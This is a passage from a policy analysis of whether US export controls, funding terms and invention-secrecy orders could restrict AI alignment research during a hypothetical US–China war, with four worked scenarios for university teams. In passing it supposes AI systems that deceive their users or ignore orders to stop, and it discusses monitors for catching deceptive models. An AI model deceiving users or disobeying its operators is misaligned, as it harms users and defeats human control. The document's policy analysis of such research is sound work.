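COGR has raised further problems with a later study that used the same method, ISDP's *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?* (2026). A co-author of a paper in the study may have contributed very little, or may have moved to the listed institution after doing the work. Many of the papers report research done before the current security rules took effect. One of the study's authors is a lead investigator for the House committee, so the study is not an independent check on the committee's findings.

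The number of Pentagon-funded papers in the 2024 count also declined after peaking in 2018. *A Quantitative Assessment of Department of Defense S&T Publication Collaborations*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows a similar decline since 2019.

The committee answers that it still expected more than 500 such papers in 2024, after years of warnings. It also argues that collaborations are valuable partly for know-how that never reaches print, which a literature search would miss. Moolenaar's main answer is that taxpayers should not pay for research with a rival's defence sector, whether or not anyone can trace the result to a weapon. That is a reasonable rule for spending public money, but a much weaker reason to narrow the exclusion in the export rules, which also covers research that taxpayers did not fund.

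### The argument from AI

The committee worries about what a partner learns in the laboratory. Some people worry that in AI a published paper is enough to pass on a method, because a laboratory with enough computing power can often try it immediately. The concern is greatest when a rival is short of advanced chips, because a published method that saves computing power partly offsets American chip controls.

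This argument supports a different kind of restriction from the committee's. If the main worry is know-how that is never published, the government should limit who joins a project, not what it publishes. If the paper alone is enough, barring Chinese co-authors achieves little, because engineers in Beijing can read the result the day it appears. Which case applies can depend on the project. A paper can explain a short algorithm well, but running a training job on thousands of chips takes experience that papers rarely convey.

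American researchers also learn from methods published in China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed account of how it had trained a model to reason through problems, and American researchers were soon building on it. A rival at war would probably stop publishing such work, so the United States might lose this benefit when the stakes were highest. Even so, a peacetime ban on American AI papers would have the odd result that American universities could read about Chinese methods but not American ones.

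### The case for keeping it

In 2019 the NSF asked JASON to study the risks of open research and gave it access to classified evidence. JASON's report that year, *Fundamental Research Security*, confirmed problems with Chinese institutions, including undisclosed commitments and one-sided collaborations. But it called their scale "poorly defined" and advised the NSF to support reaffirming NSDD-189. Some of what intelligence and law-enforcement officials had taken for theft appeared to be ordinary sharing between colleagues, according to a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. JASON wanted universities to treat a failure to disclose foreign commitments as a breach of research integrity, like faking data.

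JASON returned to the subject in 2024 and judged that the principles behind unrestricted fundamental research were still valid. But it advised the NSF to look for projects where releasing information could have a "significant, direct, and predictable impact on national security", and to judge them one at a time, because two projects in the same field can carry very different risks. The researcher and the programme officer would identify a sensitive project before the NSF sent it to reviewers, then agree on safeguards with the university. JASON warned that formal controls would raise the cost of research and drive some people out of it.

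Universities also argue that collaboration lets the United States see what its rivals are doing. They made this argument against the SAFE Research Act, a bill from Moolenaar that the House attached to its defence authorisation act in September 2025. The bill would have barred federal science funding for researchers who had worked with certain foreign entities in the previous five years. The presidents of the two main associations of research universities, AAU and APLU (2025), wrote that its definitions would cover study-abroad programmes, conferences and joint work with former students who had returned to China. They argued that ending such ties "foists a blindfold on the United States" when it is falling behind in some fields. They also quoted Pentagon guidance from August 2025 that the benefits of taking part in open research greatly outweigh any security gained by controlling it.

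Congress left the SAFE Research Act out of the final law. Moolenaar and Senator Jim Banks have since introduced a bill based on the government's existing lists of restricted entities. Universities have an interest in this dispute because they rely on foreign students and federal money. The Pentagon's guidance carries more weight because the department would suffer most directly if an enemy benefited from its research.

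#### Foreign-born talent

American computer science depends heavily on foreign students. JASON reported in 2019 that the number of US full-time graduate students in computer science rose from 8,627 in 1995 to 12,539 in 2015, while the number of international students rose from 7,883 to 45,970. By 2015, nearly four in five of these students were from abroad. In electrical engineering, the number of US graduate students fell by 17 per cent over the same period.

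The House committee regards similar facts as evidence of a subsidy to a rival. At one of the six universities it surveyed for *From Ph.D. to PLA*, federal grants or contracts paid 402 Chinese graduate students. The committee believes each of those posts could have gone to an American. JASON's figures suggest there were too few American applicants to fill them, at least by 2015. But those figures cover foreign students in general, so they are a better argument against excluding all Chinese students than against excluding graduates of military universities.

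Past attempts to protect American science have sometimes sent talent to a rival. The standard example is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The US government accused him of communist sympathies in 1950, kept him under partial house arrest for about five years and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he led the missile programme. Both sides of the debate can cite his case. He took valuable knowledge from the United States to China, as the committee would predict, but he did so after the government had made it impossible for him to work.

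A more recent example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that investigated and prosecuted researchers and others between 2018 and 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) analysed a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that about six in ten had considered leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. The Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) warned Congress that the SAFE Research Act would also harm Asian American researchers. The committee replies that Beijing deliberately recruits people of Chinese heritage, and that the United States targets conduct, not ancestry. That may explain the government's suspicion, but it doesn't address the loss of scientists who leave.

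#### Foreign substitutes

Restrictions work best when a rival cannot get the same knowledge elsewhere. Caroline Wagner (2025), writing for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, compared the United States and China in the Nature Index, which counts papers in leading science journals. In 2020 the United States had 29,172 papers and China had 19,097. By 2023 the gap had shrunk to 7 per cent, and in 2024 China moved clearly ahead, partly because Chinese scientists who had returned home were publishing from China.

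JASON sensibly concluded in 2024 that protecting American results will not be enough to keep the lead, because China's own research will increasingly drive its military development. It based this on China's rising research spending and its output of new PhDs, which is well ahead of America's. Counts of papers measure quantity rather than quality, though, and China may still need American help with particular techniques.

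### Should alignment research stay open in a war?

People who would restrict alignment research can argue that armed forces most need AI to be reliable. A commander will hesitate to give control of a drone swarm to software that may ignore orders. A published method that makes AI agents follow instructions would remove that doubt for the enemy as well, whatever its author intended. The White House's August 2026 strategy lists AI and autonomy as one of three priority areas for battlefield dominance, along with undersea and space technology. A government that ranks the technology so highly will be reluctant to share methods for making it reliable.

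One of the committee's case studies in *Fox in the Henhouse* comes close to this position. It concerns a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of step-by-step choices with uncertain results. American researchers funded by the Navy, the Army and NASA wrote it with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, which does a great deal of defence research. The committee wrote that the paper's methods have direct uses in autonomous systems and electronic warfare.

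The mathematics is a poor reason to call the paper military. Markov decision processes date from the 1950s and underlie reinforcement learning, which companies use to train chatbots to follow instructions. If using this mathematics made a paper military, almost any technical alignment paper would qualify. The Navy grant is better evidence, because its title refers to planning missions for swarms of autonomous systems under attack. It would be hard to claim that an alignment project with a similar grant had no military use.

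Mark and Scher want a secrecy law for AI for a different reason. They argue that publication could help someone build a system nobody can control. Some alignment work could also have this effect, since a method that makes models more useful gives companies a reason to build bigger ones.

Others think every country is safer if its rivals can control their own AI. An autonomous weapon that misread a radar signal and ignored an order to stop could widen a war against the wishes of both governments. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and others took a limited version of this view in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), comparing some kinds of safety research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for customers. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025),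 Ben Bucknall and colleagues weighed the danger that cooperation would spread dangerous capabilities or sensitive information. They thought the most suitable subjects for cooperation were shared protocols and ways of verifying what an AI system is or does. Neither group argued that rivals should share every method that makes AI more reliable.

In the 1960s American officials told the Soviet Union about the coded locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, hoping it would adopt something similar. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) found that such sharing is harder when the safety technology is complex, because helping a rival install it can reveal how the weapons work. For alignment, this favours publishing a general method over helping a foreign military apply it. A government that trusts its locks may also be willing to deploy more weapons, and this drawback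 applies to AI as well.

The need for outside checking is a stronger argument for openness because it does not depend on how the enemy behaves. JASON considers openness essential for validating results as well as for making discoveries. If a company reports that its monitor catches models that deceive their users, other researchers need to know how the monitor works to look for cases it misses. A wartime government might let cleared experts do this in secret, but it would lose the many foreign researchers who could not get clearances, and the public would have to trust a small group chosen by the government.

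#### The Corson criteria

The Corson panel would have limited a project only if it met all four of its conditions. Alignment research can usually meet the conditions on speed and military use. Supporters of restriction have more trouble showing that a rival would soon gain a significant military advantage. A general method for detecting deception might take years to affect a weapon, if it ever did, while a tested way of keeping drones to their instructions when their radio links fail could matter within months.

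The condition about sources is even harder to meet, because Chinese universities do their own alignment research. In 2023, for example, a group at Peking University published Safe RLHF, a method for training a model to be helpful while limiting harmful answers. Most academic alignment papers therefore do not meet the panel's test for restriction. The most likely exceptions are findings that depend on access to an unreleased American model, or that expose a weakness in a model the US military uses.

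A war would make this condition harder to judge. If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing and American scientists had cut their ties with them, officials would know less about what China could already do and might wrongly assume that an American result was unique. This is a practical example of the blindfold the universities warned about, and a reason to keep some contact with Chinese researchers in peacetime.

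The criteria also leave out the best argument for sharing, because the panel asked what the Soviet Union would gain from a technology but not whether the United States would benefit if the Soviets had it. A dependable way to shut down a runaway AI agent could meet all four conditions and still be worth publishing. But supporters of openness would have to show that an enemy would use the method to control its own systems, and they have little evidence about how armed forces would behave under the pressure of war.

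## Four alignment projects in a wartime scenario

Suppose the United States and China go to war over Taiwan. On the first day, the president declares a national emergency under IEEPA, the emergency sanctions law. Congress does not declare war, and it passes no new law for six months. The scenario starts from the rules in force in early December 2026, so NSDD-189 stands and the EAR still contain the fundamental research exclusion, though officials could change either without Congress. Because Congress has not declared war, the Trading with the Enemy Act's ban on writing to people in enemy territory does not apply.

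Four teams at accredited US universities are working on alignment projects when the fighting starts. A conclusion below is "settled" if a statute, a regulation or a binding Supreme Court ruling answers the question. All other conclusions are judgments, including almost every prediction about what a judge would do during a war.

### The federally funded interpretability group

Ten people funded by a Pentagon basic-research grant study how an openly released model arrives at its answers. Six are Americans. The others are two Chinese citizens, an Indian and a German, none of whom is a permanent resident.

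The exclusion clearly covers the group's results because the model is public and nobody has accepted a restriction. All ten may therefore read every draft on the first day of the war.

The government would therefore find it easier to restrict the people than the paper. Its quickest tool is a proclamation suspending the entry of Chinese researchers, like the one of May 2020, and it could take effect within days. A Chinese member who had gone home for a visit could not return, but the proclamation would not let the government remove a member already in the laboratory. The Alien Enemies Act might allow the government to do so if the president treated an attack on Guam as an invasion.

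Using the grant would be slower but could affect all four foreign members. The Pentagon might offer the next instalment with a clause requiring its approval for certain staff. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists limits on "non-U.S. citizens" among its examples of national security controls, and a clause in that form would exclude the German along with the Chinese. Imposing the clause would probably take weeks, judging by the two weeks the Pentagon allowed for its August 2026 audits.

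The first sign of tighter restrictions would probably be more paperwork. In March 2026 Mayer Brown already expected more awards to require security plans, staff disclosures and monitoring after funding arrives. The programme officer might ask for a list of project members by citizenship, or the research office might ask who holds a foreign scholarship. Scholarships matter because, according to the AAU, the Pentagon's funding ban extends to people who receive support from a listed institution.

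The principal investigator should read any amendment before the university accepts it, and ask the contracting officer to confirm in writing that the work is fundamental research. The group should also post its finished papers before a new clause takes effect. If the Pentagon insists on the clause, the university can refuse the money, or the group can split the work. The Americans would keep the restricted grant, and all ten members would work on a separate project with foundation money and its own accounts and records. Once the university signs the amendment, the investigator could no longer show the German member unpublished results from the restricted project without violating the award's terms and risking export penalties.

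A judge would very probably uphold the entry ban. Under the Supreme Court's 2018 travel-ban ruling, presidents have broad power to exclude foreigners on grounds that look neutral, and a wartime ban on an enemy country's citizens falls easily within that power. The limit on foreign staff would probably be upheld too, because the government is choosing whom it pays, though no binding decision covers it. The university would have a better chance against a clause that let the agency block papers, since it could cite *Stanford v. Sullivan*.

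If the State Department instead targeted people for their opinions about AI, the group could rely on Judge Boasberg's ruling in the case about content-moderation researchers. He suspended that policy four months after the plaintiffs sued. A student whose visa expired in the second month of the war would have left before a ruling that took as long.

A new statute would hurt this group mainly by removing its alternatives. If Congress barred all federal agencies from funding AI projects with Chinese members, the group could not avoid the Pentagon's terms by applying to the NSF. The university could also no longer rely on NSDD-189 in its argument. The group could still use foundation money, unless Congress applied the ban to any university that takes federal funds.

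### The professor and her preprint

An American professor has a general method for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users. A foundation paid for the work, she tested the method on public models, and she plans to post the paper and code on the tenth day of the war.

She may do so. The EAR do not cover the work while she intends to publish it, or the paper once it is online. The classification order does not apply because the government neither paid for her results nor controls them. These points are settled. IEEPA's protection for informational materials should also stop the president from using the emergency to block a finished paper, although no court has decided how far the protection's exception for export-controlled material extends.

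The fastest option is for an official to call her and ask her to wait, which could be done in an afternoon but would work only if she agreed. Compelling her would take longer. Commerce could amend its rule on published information, but that would probably take weeks even in a hurry. The Justice Department could ask a judge for an emergency order within a day, but only if it knew about the paper, and it would have no statute to support its request.

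All these routes depend on reaching her before she posts. If Commerce amended its rule on the ninth day and she posted anyway, she could face up to 20 years in prison. The basic inflation-adjusted civil penalty limit was $374,474 per violation as of January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. If Commerce amended the rule on the eleventh day, the government could not punish the posting, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It might still treat a revised version with new experiments as a new release. She should post the complete paper the first time, with its code and appendices, because Commerce could control by letter anything she held back.

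Early signs might come from people she knows. A former student who now works at an agency might ask what she is working on, or her dean might suggest that she postpone a talk. Conference organisers might start asking attendees for their citizenship. The clearest sign would be a notice in the Federal Register amending part 734 of the EAR, and she could ask the university's export office to check for one each morning. If someone asks her to wait, she has little reason to agree, because her paper exposes no flaw that a company needs time to fix. If she does agree, she can insist on written terms with an end date.

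If the government went to court to stop her from posting, it would probably lose, because her method threatens no immediate harm. The presumption against prior restraints is settled law, but how a judge would apply it in wartime is uncertain. Even if the government eventually lost, it might still get most of what it wanted, because a temporary order as long as the one against *The Progressive*, about six months, would last for this whole scenario.

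If Commerce had already amended the rule, she should sue before posting, and the lack of a binding deadline for licence decisions would help her case.

A declaration of war would probably not stop the researcher from posting her paper, though she would need a licence to email it to China. A new secrecy law for AI would require her to get permission before posting. It would also give the government the statutory authority that some justices thought it lacked in the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, so her best remaining argument would be the First Amendment.

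### The evaluation of an unreleased model

A team of six tests a company's unreleased model for deceptive behaviour by sending it questions over the internet. One member is a Canadian postdoctoral researcher, and another is a Chinese doctoral student on a fellowship. The confidentiality agreement requires the company's approval for any paper.

It is settled that the exclusion does not cover this project's findings while the company can veto their publication, and that it never covers a confidential model a team receives as an input.

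Officials could cut off the university's access to a model without contacting the university, by having the company leave it off the list of users. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its coming GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Under that month's voluntary framework for new models, the government also helps developers choose the trusted partners who get early access (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*).

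If the company refused, Commerce could send it an "is informed" letter with a deadline as short as the 90 minutes Anthropic got. The text of the letter to Anthropic wasn't public until Bloomberg published it four days later, so an evaluation team might have to stop work without knowing exactly what the company's letter prohibited.

Access might return in stages. When Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, it also exempted their foreign-national employees (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On the same terms, the Canadian, who is employed by the university, could go back to work if Commerce approved the university. The Chinese student might not qualify, because a fellowship does not always count as employment.

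The team would also have to check its software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies that a control can extend to foreign staff who use a model indirectly, through internal tools or systems that send it requests automatically. Evaluation teams often run programs that send a model thousands of questions. If the Chinese student can start such a program or read its output, the university should assume she has access to the model.

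The team can do most to protect itself before the war. It can renegotiate the agreement so that the company's review falls within the exclusion's limits and the company must tell the university at once if officials restrict the model. It can also run the same tests on a public model, which keeps the testing method and at least some of the findings inside the exclusion. After a letter arrives, the team should stop all use of the model and ask the company whether the letter covers the university. It can probably keep analysing saved transcripts, because the June letter named the models but not their answers, although the confidentiality agreement still controls who sees the transcripts.

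The company or the university can also apply for a licence, which Commerce aims to decide on in about 30 days. When partners apply together under the section of ECRA that Lutnick cited, Commerce may require them to name each foreign participant, according to the text on FindLaw, so the university should have that list ready.

A company is probably expecting a restriction if it suddenly asks its outside testers for their nationalities, adds a citizenship question to its login page, or postpones a release without explaining why. The export office might also receive a letter asking who has used the model. A team that works with Anthropic has already had a general warning. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that when Lutnick lifted the June controls, he reserved the right to restore them if circumstances changed. A war with China would be such a change.

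A court would be unlikely to restore the team's access within six months. The team's best argument is that remote use is not an export, but no judge has ruled on that, and a wartime judge would probably leave a letter in force during the lawsuit. Unless officials had coerced the company, it is settled that the First Amendment would not help the team if the company refused to approve the paper.

Congress could remove the team's argument about remote access by passing the Remote Access Security Act, but it could also protect outside testing by exempting accredited testers, including named foreign members. Rozenshtein points out that a control on model weights might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government, and he wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined process.

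### The training method that a defence agency wants to keep secret

Two professors and three doctoral students have found a way to train AI agents to follow instructions more reliably, even after the agents lose contact with their operators. A foundation paid for the work. The university's technology office filed a provisional patent application eight days ago, and the paper is not yet online. An Air Force research office has read the abstract of a forthcoming talk and wants the method kept secret.

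The exclusion covers the method as long as the team intends to publish it. That is settled, but the exclusion only keeps the results outside export controls. It does not protect the team from the Invention Secrecy Act, which applies because the university has filed a patent application.

The older text in FAS's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out two procedures for ordering secrecy. If the government has a property interest in an invention, the patent office must order secrecy when the agency believes disclosure might harm national security. For a private invention, the patent office must first decide that disclosure might be harmful and let the defence agencies inspect the application. The Air Force would need this longer procedure here. If a federal grant had paid part of the cost, the government would normally have a licence to use the invention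 and could argue for the shorter procedure.

The statute sets no deadline for either procedure, but it forbids inventors to file abroad without a licence for six months after filing in the United States, which gives the government time to review the application. An agency that already knew which application it wanted to restrict could probably get an order within days or weeks. Such orders are rare in peacetime, and Nestor calculates that private inventors received an average of 15 a year over five years. But the Defense Technology Security Administration, the Pentagon office that reviews exports of military technology, requested 46 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from two the year before, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

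The team may lawfully post the paper until an order arrives. Whether it should is harder to decide, because the result is one of the few in alignment that could soon help an enemy's armed forces. If the team waits, it should get the Air Force's terms in writing.

Once an order arrived, all five researchers would have to stop talking about the method or risk two years in prison, and the students could not put it in their theses. If the president's proclamation named the Act, the order would last until six months after the emergency ended. The team could appeal, ask for the milder export-control type of order, or seek publicity. Publicity worked for George Davida within about two months, but that was in peacetime.

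Compensation would come slowly. The university could not claim it until the patent office had notified it that, apart from the order, its application could be granted. The office does not examine provisional applications, so the university would first have to file a full one. If the agency and the university could not agree on a sum, the agency could pay up to 75 per cent of what it thought fair, and the university could sue for the rest.

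The Air Force might propose, as a compromise, that the team publish its results without the training recipe. The recipe would become subject to the EAR as soon as the team agreed, and Commerce could then require a licence by letter. The maximum sentence for disclosing the recipe to a foreign colleague without that licence would be 20 years, compared with two years for violating a secrecy order.

The answer depends heavily on who paid for the work and whether the university applied for a patent. If the Air Force had paid under a contract, it could classify the method, but under a grant the university would have room to object. Without federal money or a patent application, the Air Force could only ask the university to keep the method secret or offer it a classified contract for the next stage.

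An offer like this is one of the early signs. An agency may also ask to see the slides, suggest moving the talk to a closed session, or invite one of the professors to a classified briefing. The technology office should tell the researchers at once if anyone asks when it filed the application.

No court has tested a secrecy order against the First Amendment, so any prediction of a ruling is a judgment. Nestor argues that an order on a private inventor may be an unconstitutional prior restraint under the Pentagon Papers decision. She says the claim is hard to get heard, because the government can invoke its state-secrets privilege and may lift the order before a judge rules. She wants Congress to preserve the claim after an order ends. A wartime judge would probably leave the order in force, because the government would have statutory authority, the university chose to file the patent application,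 and the military use is easy to explain. Without an application, a judge would probably refuse a long ban on publication but might allow a short one.

A new law would change this case more than the other three. If Congress created a secrecy category for AI findings, as Mark and Scher propose, the government could restrict the method regardless of who funded it or whether anyone had sought a patent, and publishing it first would be a crime.

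### The four results

The table assumes that none of the teams has signed anything new since the war began.

| | Interpretability group | Professor's preprint | Evaluation of a company model | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exclusion cover the results? | Yes (settled) | Yes (settled) | No, while the company can block the paper (settled) | Yes, but it gives no protection from a secrecy order (settled) |
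| Fastest route | Entry ban, then a new grant clause | Request to wait | Request or "is informed" letter to the company | Secrecy order on the patent application |
| Time needed | Days for the ban, weeks for the clause (judgment) | Hours, if she agrees | Hours; 90 minutes in June 2026 | Days or weeks (judgment) |
| Early sign | Questions about members' citizenship | Request to delay a talk | Company asks for testers' nationalities | Question about the patent filing date |
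| Best response | Publish finished work; negotiate or refuse the clause | Post the complete paper at once | Limit the company's review in advance; repeat the tests on a public model | Decide whether to publish before filing for a patent |
| Maximum prison sentence | 20 years, if sharing results breaks the award and the export rules | None under current rules; 20 years if Commerce amends them first | 20 years for wilfully breaking the licence requirement | Two years for breaking a secrecy order |
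| Probable court result | Government wins on entry and staffing, and may lose on a publication veto (judgment) | Government loses, perhaps after months of delay (judgment) | No ruling in time to restore access (judgment) | Order stays in force during the war (judgment) |
| Effect of a new law | Could close off other federal funding | Could require permission to publish | Could confirm control of remote access, or exempt testers | Could impose secrecy without a patent application |
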